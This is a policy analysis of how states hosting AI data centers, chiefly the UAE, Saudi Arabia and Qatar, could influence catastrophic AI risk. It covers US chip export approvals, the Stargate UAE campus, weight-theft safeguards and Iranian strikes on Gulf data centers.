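# Engaging the Gulf states, India and other AI data center hosts on catastrophic AI risk

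## What compute hosts are and what a host state can do

A compute host is a country with large AI data centers on its territory, finished or under construction, whoever owns or uses them. The United States and China are by far the biggest. Smaller hosts include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Malaysia and several of its neighbors, and Brazil. These states have none of the leading AI developers, but they have land, electricity or money to offer. Some also invest in the leading AI companies, and all of them vote in international bodies that discuss AI.

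AI risk organizations, meaning the non-profits, research groups and funders whose main concern is a catastrophe caused by AI, appear to pay these countries little attention. Most of their policy work is aimed at Washington, London and Brussels, with some dialogue with Beijing. They may have overlooked governments that matter, or their neglect may be sensible if a country that houses other people's computers has no real say over what happens on them. Which explanation is right depends on what a host state can do.

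### Compute and catastrophic risk

Compute is the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the power and buildings those chips need. Training is the long computation that produces a model, which is stored as a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model. Running the model to answer users, called inference, takes further computation every time. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

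Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The usual examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and a model that escapes the oversight of the people running it. A company may train a dangerous model in a data center, a thief or foreign intelligence service may copy the model's weights from it, or an unvetted customer may rent its chips. A data center is also one of the places where someone can turn off a model that is already doing harm.

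Researchers became interested in governing AI through hardware because hardware is hard to hide. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), a census of public cloud sites, points out that regulators can observe and measure compute far more easily than data or algorithms. Chips have to be physically located somewhere, so the state that hosts them has territorial jurisdiction over them. This is the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction, and small states have it as well as large ones.

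### Four layers of control

Four parties can each have some control over the same data center. The state where it stands makes and enforces the law there. The owner of the chips paid for them and decides who gets them. The operator runs the machines day to day, rents out capacity and holds the administrative passwords. The user trains or runs models on them. Different parties from different countries often fill these roles. At Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, the likely chip owner is the Emirati company G42 and the user is OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

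The first layer does not settle the others, though much writing on the subject treats it as if it did. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Under international law, a state has authority over conduct on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). A data center in Riyadh with an American operator therefore falls under both Saudi and American law. For example, under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe it, American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that a US company holds, whatever country the servers are in. Chinese law may apply to Chinese operators abroad in a similar way.

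A legal claim does not amount to control either. Richardson and colleagues say that a government's ability to compel access to data or stop a customer from using chips depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, also distinguish between the positions a country's companies hold in the AI production chain and those located on its territory. They link Swiss companies to nine positions but find only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnamese companies have one position and Vietnamese territory has four. Neither a company link nor a territorial link establishes government control by itself.

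*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) considers the nationality of the chip vendor as well as where a data center is and who owns it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports some of the study's results. To pass the strictest test it reports, a country must have data centers on its own territory that are run by domestically owned cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass. But this result comes from a census of nine large cloud providers, which leaves out smaller local ones. That is a serious omission for the Gulf, where state-backed local companies are behind some of the biggest projects.

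American vendors now sell "sovereign" products to governments that want more independence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers instead of ending it.

### How compute is spread across countries

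The standard unit for comparing fleets of different chips is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

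Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, including all of Europe, share the remaining 18% or so. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a higher combined share for the two countries, estimating that about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is under American and Chinese control. This second figure measures control rather than location, and an American company can control chips in Norway or Malaysia.

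Cloud regions with AI chips are spread much more evenly across countries than compute is. (A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centers that a provider sells as one location.) Hawkins and colleagues found 132 such regions in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, ITPro reports. By that count, the United States has a fifth of the world's AI cloud regions but nearly three quarters of the compute. Hosting a region is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a country could interrupt.

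Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American companies also tend to run the expensive sites abroad, though the evidence on operators is older and weaker. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the value, and domestic companies 11%. More than a third of the value had no identifiable operator, and the data end before the large Gulf announcements of 2025.

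The numbers are smaller still for individual AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five American developers in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is roughly a third of Stanford's world total, if the two estimates are comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, so a host that wants to influence OpenAI may end up negotiating with Microsoft or Oracle.

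The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate holds, more than four fifths of the compute in existence two years from now has not yet been made, and its location is still open. Hosts can appear quickly. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted three public cloud regions in the UAE and two in Qatar, none with any of the Nvidia AI chips in their census. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* now lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. These projects may not all be built, and the same forecast assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold only about 11% of the world's compute at the end of the decade.

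### The powers of a host and their limits

A host state can grant or withhold permits and electricity, inspect a site, issue court orders, seize equipment and deny a customer access. Each power works best at a different stage of a data center's life.

Permits and grid connections matter most before construction. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the returns on data centers in different countries and finds that speed matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. The United States and the UAE lead its ranking. The paper estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. A company should be willing to pay at least double the American electricity price to open a year sooner. A government that can deliver power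 quickly is therefore offering something worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it could ask for safety commitments in exchange.

Other countries can make the same offer, which is a problem for the host. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute and is priced about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. Modest worries about regulation, financing or trust can therefore cancel out the advantage of cheap power. An unusual safety requirement could raise such worries if buyers took it as a sign of unpredictable rules. It could also reassure them, since Lokshin lists enforceable data governance and stable regulation among the things that make a host credible.

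Once a data center is built, the host government gains bargaining power because the company cannot move the building. The government can then raise its demands. Political economists call this pattern, familiar from mines and oil fields, the obsolescing bargain. It applies only partly to data centers, because their chips become outdated within a few years and a company that feels cheated can stop sending new ones.

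Inspection is suitable once a data center is operating. Norway requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that hosts of training-grade chips could go further and demand an audit of algorithms and data sets before a training run begins. Hosts could also require operators to run know-your-customer checks to establish who is renting their chips and who owns that customer. An inspector can count servers and read the electricity meter, but working out what the servers are computing is much harder and requires the operator's records and trained government staff. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely through the cloud.

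A court order can compel the operator to hand over such records or to cut off a customer. It binds any local subsidiary, staff and assets the operator has. If the engineers and passwords are abroad, enforcing it requires the parent company's cooperation, and the parent may say that its home country's law forbids compliance.

A host state needs less cooperation to seize chips. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers took 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million, at Kuala Lumpur airport because the shipment allegedly lacked the permit for onward movement. Crates at an airport are easy to seize, but a government that took over a working data center would get the chips without the people and software that run them, and it could expect no more chips afterward. A host's physical control could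 serve as a safeguard, but it also worries people concerned with catastrophe, because a state that can enter the building by force might be able to copy the model weights inside.

A host state's bluntest tool is to refuse access or cut the power. How much this hurts a company depends on how easily it can go elsewhere. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from a copy in another country if they have spare chips there. Spare chips are scarce in 2026, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the buildout. This scarcity makes a sudden loss of capacity more harmful to a developer, which gives more leverage to any host that already has chips running. Inference for local users is also harder to move than training, because services such as voice assistants respond more slowly when the server is far away.

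### US export licenses

The same scarcity strengthens the United States more than it strengthens host states, which need chips to use any of the powers described so far. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. US law still covers these chips because it extends to foreign-made products that rely on American technology, and it continues to apply when a buyer re-exports them to a third country.

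An export license is US government permission to send a controlled product abroad. The seller applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and then approves, refuses or approves with conditions. The conditions can cover the physical security of the site, the screening of customers and reports on where the chips are. Requirements vary by country, and close partners in Country Group A:5 can receive advanced chips largely without a license. In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as the researcher Lennart Heim recalled in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

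In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen partners, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, each faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. Small orders did not count toward the ceiling, and companies that passed a US security review could exceed it. A US cloud company with that approval could still place no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

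Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The US government has since dealt with many hosts through separate agreements and narrower rules. In November 2026, it moved to tighten chip restrictions on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026).

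A fixed ceiling left host governments little to negotiate. They can now offer investment or security guarantees in return for chips, but Washington can revise the terms at any time. Licensing also has a gap, as Heim stressed in the same discussion, because chips can be used remotely. A company that cannot import them may still rent them over the internet from a data center in Malaysia or elsewhere. Closing that gap requires checking customers, and the host is well placed to make operators do so.

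### Capital, votes and markets

A state can also influence AI companies without hosting any chips, most directly by investing capital. In 2025 the Emirati fund MGX helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, and the Saudi company HUMAIN, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, committed to data centers on a similar scale, according to ORF Middle East. Both countries still depend on American chips and on the firms that operate the facilities. An investor gains influence over a company only if it obtains something along with its shares, such as a board seat, a right to information or the ability to withhold the next round of funding.

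Compute hosts can influence other governments by voting in international bodies and convening summits. Qatar's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States, and a state that hosts a summit has a large say over the agenda and guest list. Few decisions made in these settings bind companies, so they take effect slowly, through the standards and institutions that governments later build on them.

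A state with a large market can influence a developer that has no data center there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues contrast the United States, which has jurisdiction over the developers, with the European Union, which influences them through access to an important market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) extends that idea to states without a frontier developer. These states cannot regulate a model when it is created, but their markets, regional influence or regulation can affect how companies deploy it and what developers must demonstrate. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, is the clearest candidate for market leverage, while Qatar has little.

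Using any of these means risks retaliation. Most states get frontier models from foreign companies over the internet, and *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that continued access depends on those companies' commercial decisions and on foreign regulators. Suppliers' governments may also attach conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. A small customer might lose its service for making a demand that a large one could make safely.

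Leverage, then, is whatever a state can grant, refuse or demand so that an AI company or another government changes what it does. It varies too much from country to country for a general verdict on hosts, so the cases have to be taken one at a time, with the same four questions for each:

- What does the state control, among the territory, the chips, the operator and the user, and through its capital, votes or market?
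- What can it refuse or demand, and what would doing so cost it?
- Who has engaged it on catastrophic risk, in the sense of sustained advice, dialogue, training, joint research or funding?
- What came of that work, in rules, commitments or changed behavior?

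## Chip exports to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each negotiated with the US government for permission to buy advanced American chips. The Emirati government and ten companies can now bring Nvidia's best chips into the UAE without a license. Saudi Arabia's state AI company has conditional approval for a modest number, and Qatar has a conditional promise of many more.

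### Who controls Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a campus that the Emirati and US governments plan to expand to 5 gigawatts. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the likely owner of the chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The host state and the chip owner are therefore the same party for most purposes.

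American companies hold the other two layers, operation and use. OpenAI is the user. When the two governments announced the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Oracle is one of G42's partners on the project.

Like any host state, the UAE could cut the electricity or close the site. Through G42, it could also decline to install more chips or to renew OpenAI's access. The public documents do not show what G42 can demand under its contract with OpenAI, such as whether it could ask to see safety tests before OpenAI runs a new model there.

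Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will draw 200 megawatts, cost $7.6 billion and hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. It expects the site to reach its full gigawatt around January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion, with about 2.02 million H100-equivalents. Compute grows eightfold while power grows only fivefold, presumably because the later buildings will have newer chips that do more computation per watt.

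The first stage of Stargate UAE equals about 1.5% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the full cluster about 12%. The 12% figure overstates the site's importance, because the world total will be much larger by 2028. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, it will pass 100 million in two years, and Stargate UAE will have about 2% of it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that campus in late 2028, two and a half times as many as in the full UAE cluster.

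The site matters more to OpenAI than to the world. Its first stage would equal about 15% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and the full cluster would exceed all of it. OpenAI's fleet is growing, so the site's actual share will be smaller. The UAE could cause OpenAI an expensive interruption, but it could not stop the company from training or running a model elsewhere.

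No one has publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts are running. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's current compute as zero. It projected that the first two buildings would be operational by December 1, but based this on satellite images from November 2025. The buildings were then only partly complete and looked three to six months behind a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, which was itself more than a year late. In September, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times said the 200 megawatts were due this year, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave the same timing in late October. The UAE Embassy, in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, promises 500 megawatts in 2026, apparently for the campus as a whole. Until the site opens, OpenAI has no computing there that the UAE could interrupt.

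### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump toured the Gulf in mid-May 2025, the same week his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. He and the Emirati president unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15. Under the terms the U.S. Department of Commerce announced, G42 would build the campus and several US companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved its computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised to stop chips from reaching unauthorized buyers, and the two governments agreed to work together to strengthen know-your-customer checks.

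In return, the UAE also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Straits Times reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Reuters's sources said that the UAE might receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so this would have been enough to supply a data center the size of Stargate UAE every year.

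Saudi Arabia had launched Humain, its state-owned AI company, that week. Humain later advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years. Qatar signed an economic partnership with the United States worth at least $1.2 trillion, but did not get a chip allowance until 18 months later.

None of these agreements changed export law, so companies still needed a US license to sell advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The official text of the Emirati agreement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them, and it gives the governments 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress. At the group's first meeting, the American side called its commitments ironclad but made access to chips depend on "demonstrable security compliance," according to Middle East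 AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

### The approvals of November 2025

On November 19, 2025, six months after the tour, the US government approved the first large sales. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. By the Middle East Institute's ratio, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which is critical of the exports, puts the figure at 100 megawatts. G42's allowance would therefore have filled at most half of the first stage of Stargate UAE. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year.

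Still, each company's allowance of 35,000 chips is large by the standards of January 2025. If 200 megawatts takes 100,000 chips and provides 253,000 H100-equivalents, each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and each company's allowance to nearly 90,000. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set a basic ceiling of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for an entire country over three years.

Under the approvals, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," and the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor compliance. The Commerce Department did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, urged it to publish them because chipmakers and data center operators need to know the rules before they invest. Publication would also have helped people worried about catastrophic risk, who cannot tell whether the requirements covered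 the theft of model weights or only the resale of hardware.

The prospect of chips changed how Emirati companies behave. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that some of them built compliance programs to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. G42 is also testing a tracking system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. G42 had already accepted binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI in an assurance agreement with Microsoft, as part of a $1.5 billion partnership announced in April 2024.

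Chips arrived slowly, with Humain receiving some in December 2025. The Emirati ambassador confirmed a first delivery to the UAE in May 2026, without giving a number. Just Security attributes the delay to concerns within the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at unease about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati ties to China.

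### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the category for close partners. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the UAE is the only country in the group that is outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier states coordinate controls on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

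The UAE did not get the group's usual freedom from chip licenses. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the requirement for the UAE by name and then exempts the following buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
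- G42 and Core42, an associated Emirati company, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, with no end date.

Both the recipient of the chips and every end user must be on this list. Other companies in the UAE still need a license, though they can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary license applications. The bureau also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, the Emirati investment fund.

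G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their exemption. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. A majority sale could give the United States authority over the chips' owner as an American company, in addition to the UAE's authority over the site, and would weaken the Emirati state's control over the hardware. But if G42 only moves its legal seat and Sheikh Tahnoun keeps control, the balance of control between the two governments at Stargate UAE would hardly change.

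Four days after the rule took effect, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states.

### The Qatar deal of November 2026

Qatar received its allowance on November 23, 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate. By comparison, Washington approved 35,000 chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025, according to the Dow Jones report *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), carried by Morningstar.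 QAI's share alone is nearly three times Humain's. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Qatar's full allowance would equal roughly 750,000 H100s, or more if Qatar buys newer models.

Qatar's control over these data centers will probably vary. Where US companies operate the chips, Qatar may have little control beyond its authority over the site. It could have much more control over QAI's chips. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported in October that QAI was already installing advanced chips with MEEZA, a Qatari operator. If QAI also installs the chips from its new allowance with MEEZA, Qatari entities will control the site, the chips and the operations, and the United States will rely on export conditions for influence there.

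Those conditions cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The Commerce Department described them as similar to the requirements in its earlier deals in the region, so they are the best public evidence of what G42 and Humain had to accept in 2025.

Eight days earlier, Qatar and the UAE had signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led accord on protecting AI supply chains. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and proposes five working groups, including one on security hubs, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Saudi Arabia is not among the ten signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The accord adds political weight to the security promises, but only the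 export conditions contain rules that an inspector could enforce at a particular data center.

### Which conditions still apply

The table compares the published terms for new chip shipments. The UAE column covers buyers on the exempt list.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | No license needed since July 2026 | Approval of November 2025 | Agreement of November 2026 |
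| Maximum | None | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Physical and remote access | No condition in the rule | Security requirements, details unpublished | Requirements on both, details unpublished |
| Customers | Recipient and end users must be on the list | Details unpublished | Know-your-customer checks |
| Reporting | No duty in the rule for chip owners | Required, details unpublished | US monitoring; no separate duty announced |
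| End date | April 6, 2027 for G42 and Core42; none for the others | None announced | End of 2028 |

The security and reporting conditions of November 2025 no longer apply to new chip shipments to the UAE's G42. According to Just Security, the licenses had also limited remote access from China, and those limits have also ended. The July rule does not address chips G42 received earlier, so it is unclear whether the old conditions still cover them.

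Some controls remain. The exemption does not override part 744 of US export law, which restricts supplying chips for certain weapons and military uses or to particular buyers. Companies headquartered in China still need a license to receive advanced chips, even at a subsidiary in the UAE. The UAE's May 2025 pledges and G42's agreement with Microsoft also still stand, but they are weaker than license conditions because the US government cannot enforce them by refusing the next shipment. The Common Operating Picture is weaker still. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised it before Congress as a voluntary step, so G42 could presumably end it whenever it chose.

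The April 2027 deadline gives the US government back some of that power. If G42 has to apply again, the bureau will consider its compliance record, so the company has a reason to maintain its security practices until then. The eight American companies have no such deadline.

### Theft of model weights

To serve users from a data center in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load a model's weights onto chips there. A thief could try to copy the weights by tampering with a server in the building or by using an administrator's password from elsewhere. Conditions on physical and remote access address both routes. A recipient in Qatar could lose its remaining chips after a breach. In the UAE, protecting weights on newly imported chips now depends mainly on the companies' own standards and contracts.

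Security that is reasonable for OpenAI may be too weak for the public, and a US license condition can require more. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to guard its model weights, and it may do so just as carefully without a condition, but it would bear only part of the damage from a theft. If the model could help with a biological attack, most of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with OpenAI. With the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn, the US government has no general license requirement in force for weights themselves.

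Export conditions also protect poorly against model theft by the host state. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both G42 and national security, so a condition on G42 would depend partly on his restraint. The July rule also allows the Emirati armed forces and other agencies to import advanced chips, on which they could run a copied model. There is no public evidence that Emirati officials plan such a theft. The safest approach for OpenAI would be to keep its most dangerous models out of the country, but none of the published terms require this.

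### Remote customers

The July rule does little about the rental of chips over the internet. It requires every end user to be on the approved list, but this probably does not apply to a company that only rents computing time, because it never receives the chips. Chinese developers could therefore gain from the rule by renting chips they cannot buy. The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, but those providers rent computing time to their own customers.

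Qatar's know-your-customer checks apply to this situation. Humain's conditions may too, judging by the Commerce Department's comparison of the deals. In the UAE, the Common Operating Picture could have a similar effect if, as the embassy describes, it identifies users continuously instead of only when they sign up.

American officials want these checks mainly to keep advanced chips from China, and the checks are less useful against other dangers. Confirming that a customer is not Chinese-owned does not show whether it is training a model to design pathogens, though it would at least give investigators the customer's name. None of the published terms for the three countries require anyone to report large training runs, test models for dangerous capabilities, or shut down a model that has escaped its operator's control. A host country could require any of these under its own law.

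### The arguments for and against the exports

The US government has justified the exports mainly on the grounds of alliance and trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the UAE's upgrade to its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. The Federal Register text adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, and runs an effective system for controlling sensitive goods. A US export control officer works there with the Emirati authorities. For Qatar, the Commerce Department cited a $2.4 billion US trade surplus and American leadership in what it calls super intelligence. None of these announcements lists the risk of an AI catastrophe among the reasons.

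Just Security objects that the United States gave up control over compute, one of its most valuable assets, and asked for very little in return. It sees no new security commitments from the UAE and no concessions on China or Russia. It warns that Chinese companies may find it easier to use American chips remotely, and that model weights may be harder to protect now that the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It has further doubts about the location because of wartime attacks on Gulf data centers.

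It also raises the issue of corruption. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency venture. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren also linked the investment to chip exports when she criticized the July rule, Freifeld reported.

Much of this criticism is sound, but Just Security overstates how much the controls were loosened. It describes G42's access to American AI technology as "near-unfettered" and writes that state-backed Emirati companies like it can buy millions of chips. But the exemption names only two Emirati companies, excludes other state-owned firms, and expires in under nine months unless the two companies become American or obtain a new approval. Just Security's point about the loss of review is stronger. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new regime leaves no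 room for debate within the administration about licenses for companies like G42. Those debates were slow, but each application gave officials a chance to add conditions.

The Middle East Institute supports the exports, arguing that American companies need Gulf computing capacity to stay ahead of China in a "compute marathon" and to serve customers in Asia and Africa. It also expects that clear standards would lead other countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

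Some who favor a partnership want the United States to bargain harder. Energy, capital and data center capacity are becoming scarce, and the Gulf states can supply them. In their view, Washington should sell the chips but ask for regular outside audits, encrypted storage of model weights, and identity checks on customers that rent large amounts of compute. It could also seek advance notice of the biggest training runs and invest alongside Gulf funds in AI safety research. They recognize that the relationship is transactional and that Gulf governments might turn to China if American technology fell behind.

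This is the most promising approach for reducing catastrophic risk because both sides currently want something from each other. But the United States has to withhold some chips until it gets the terms, and it has already given up much of that leverage with the UAE. Qatar's deal is closer to this approach, though its published conditions cover only security and customer checks. Saudi Arabia's position is the least settled. Humain wants far more than 35,000 chips, and the kingdom is likely to seek the same status as the UAE, according to Just Security.

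### Who set the terms

According to the UAE Embassy (2026), Lutnick and Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, the chairman of the UAE's Executive Affairs Authority, were appointed to start the economic framework of May 2025. The Commerce Department handled the chip approvals and the July rule, and the State Department led the San Francisco Declaration. Microsoft and G42 wrote their assurance agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments, with input from US lawmakers and national security officials.

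None of the announcements or news reports mention an AI risk organization as a negotiator or adviser. Such organizations may have advised privately, but the published terms show no sign of it. The terms cover chip diversion, site security and customer identity, which are traditional subjects of export control. AI risk researchers have written about how to secure Gulf data centers, but their recommendations are mainly for the US government.

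The UAE obtained a change in American export rules 14 months after the campus announcement. Its investments, its role in the war and its willingness to build quickly evidently give it influence in Washington, which it used to get chips on easier terms. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone asked it to use its position to promote safety, either in the talks with Washington or in G42's dealings with OpenAI.

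## Attacks on Gulf data centers in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and within days Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. More attacks on Bahrain followed, most recently in July. Amazon has given up on recovering some of its customers' data, and the UAE is redesigning its 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The damage gives some evidence of how much anyone outside the Gulf depends on its computing.

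### The strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE and another had landed near a site in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

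AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep operating if one zone fails. The March strikes disabled or degraded two of the three Emirati zones at once. On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the incident log of MongoDB, a database company that rents AWS servers. By April 30 the estimate was several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months.

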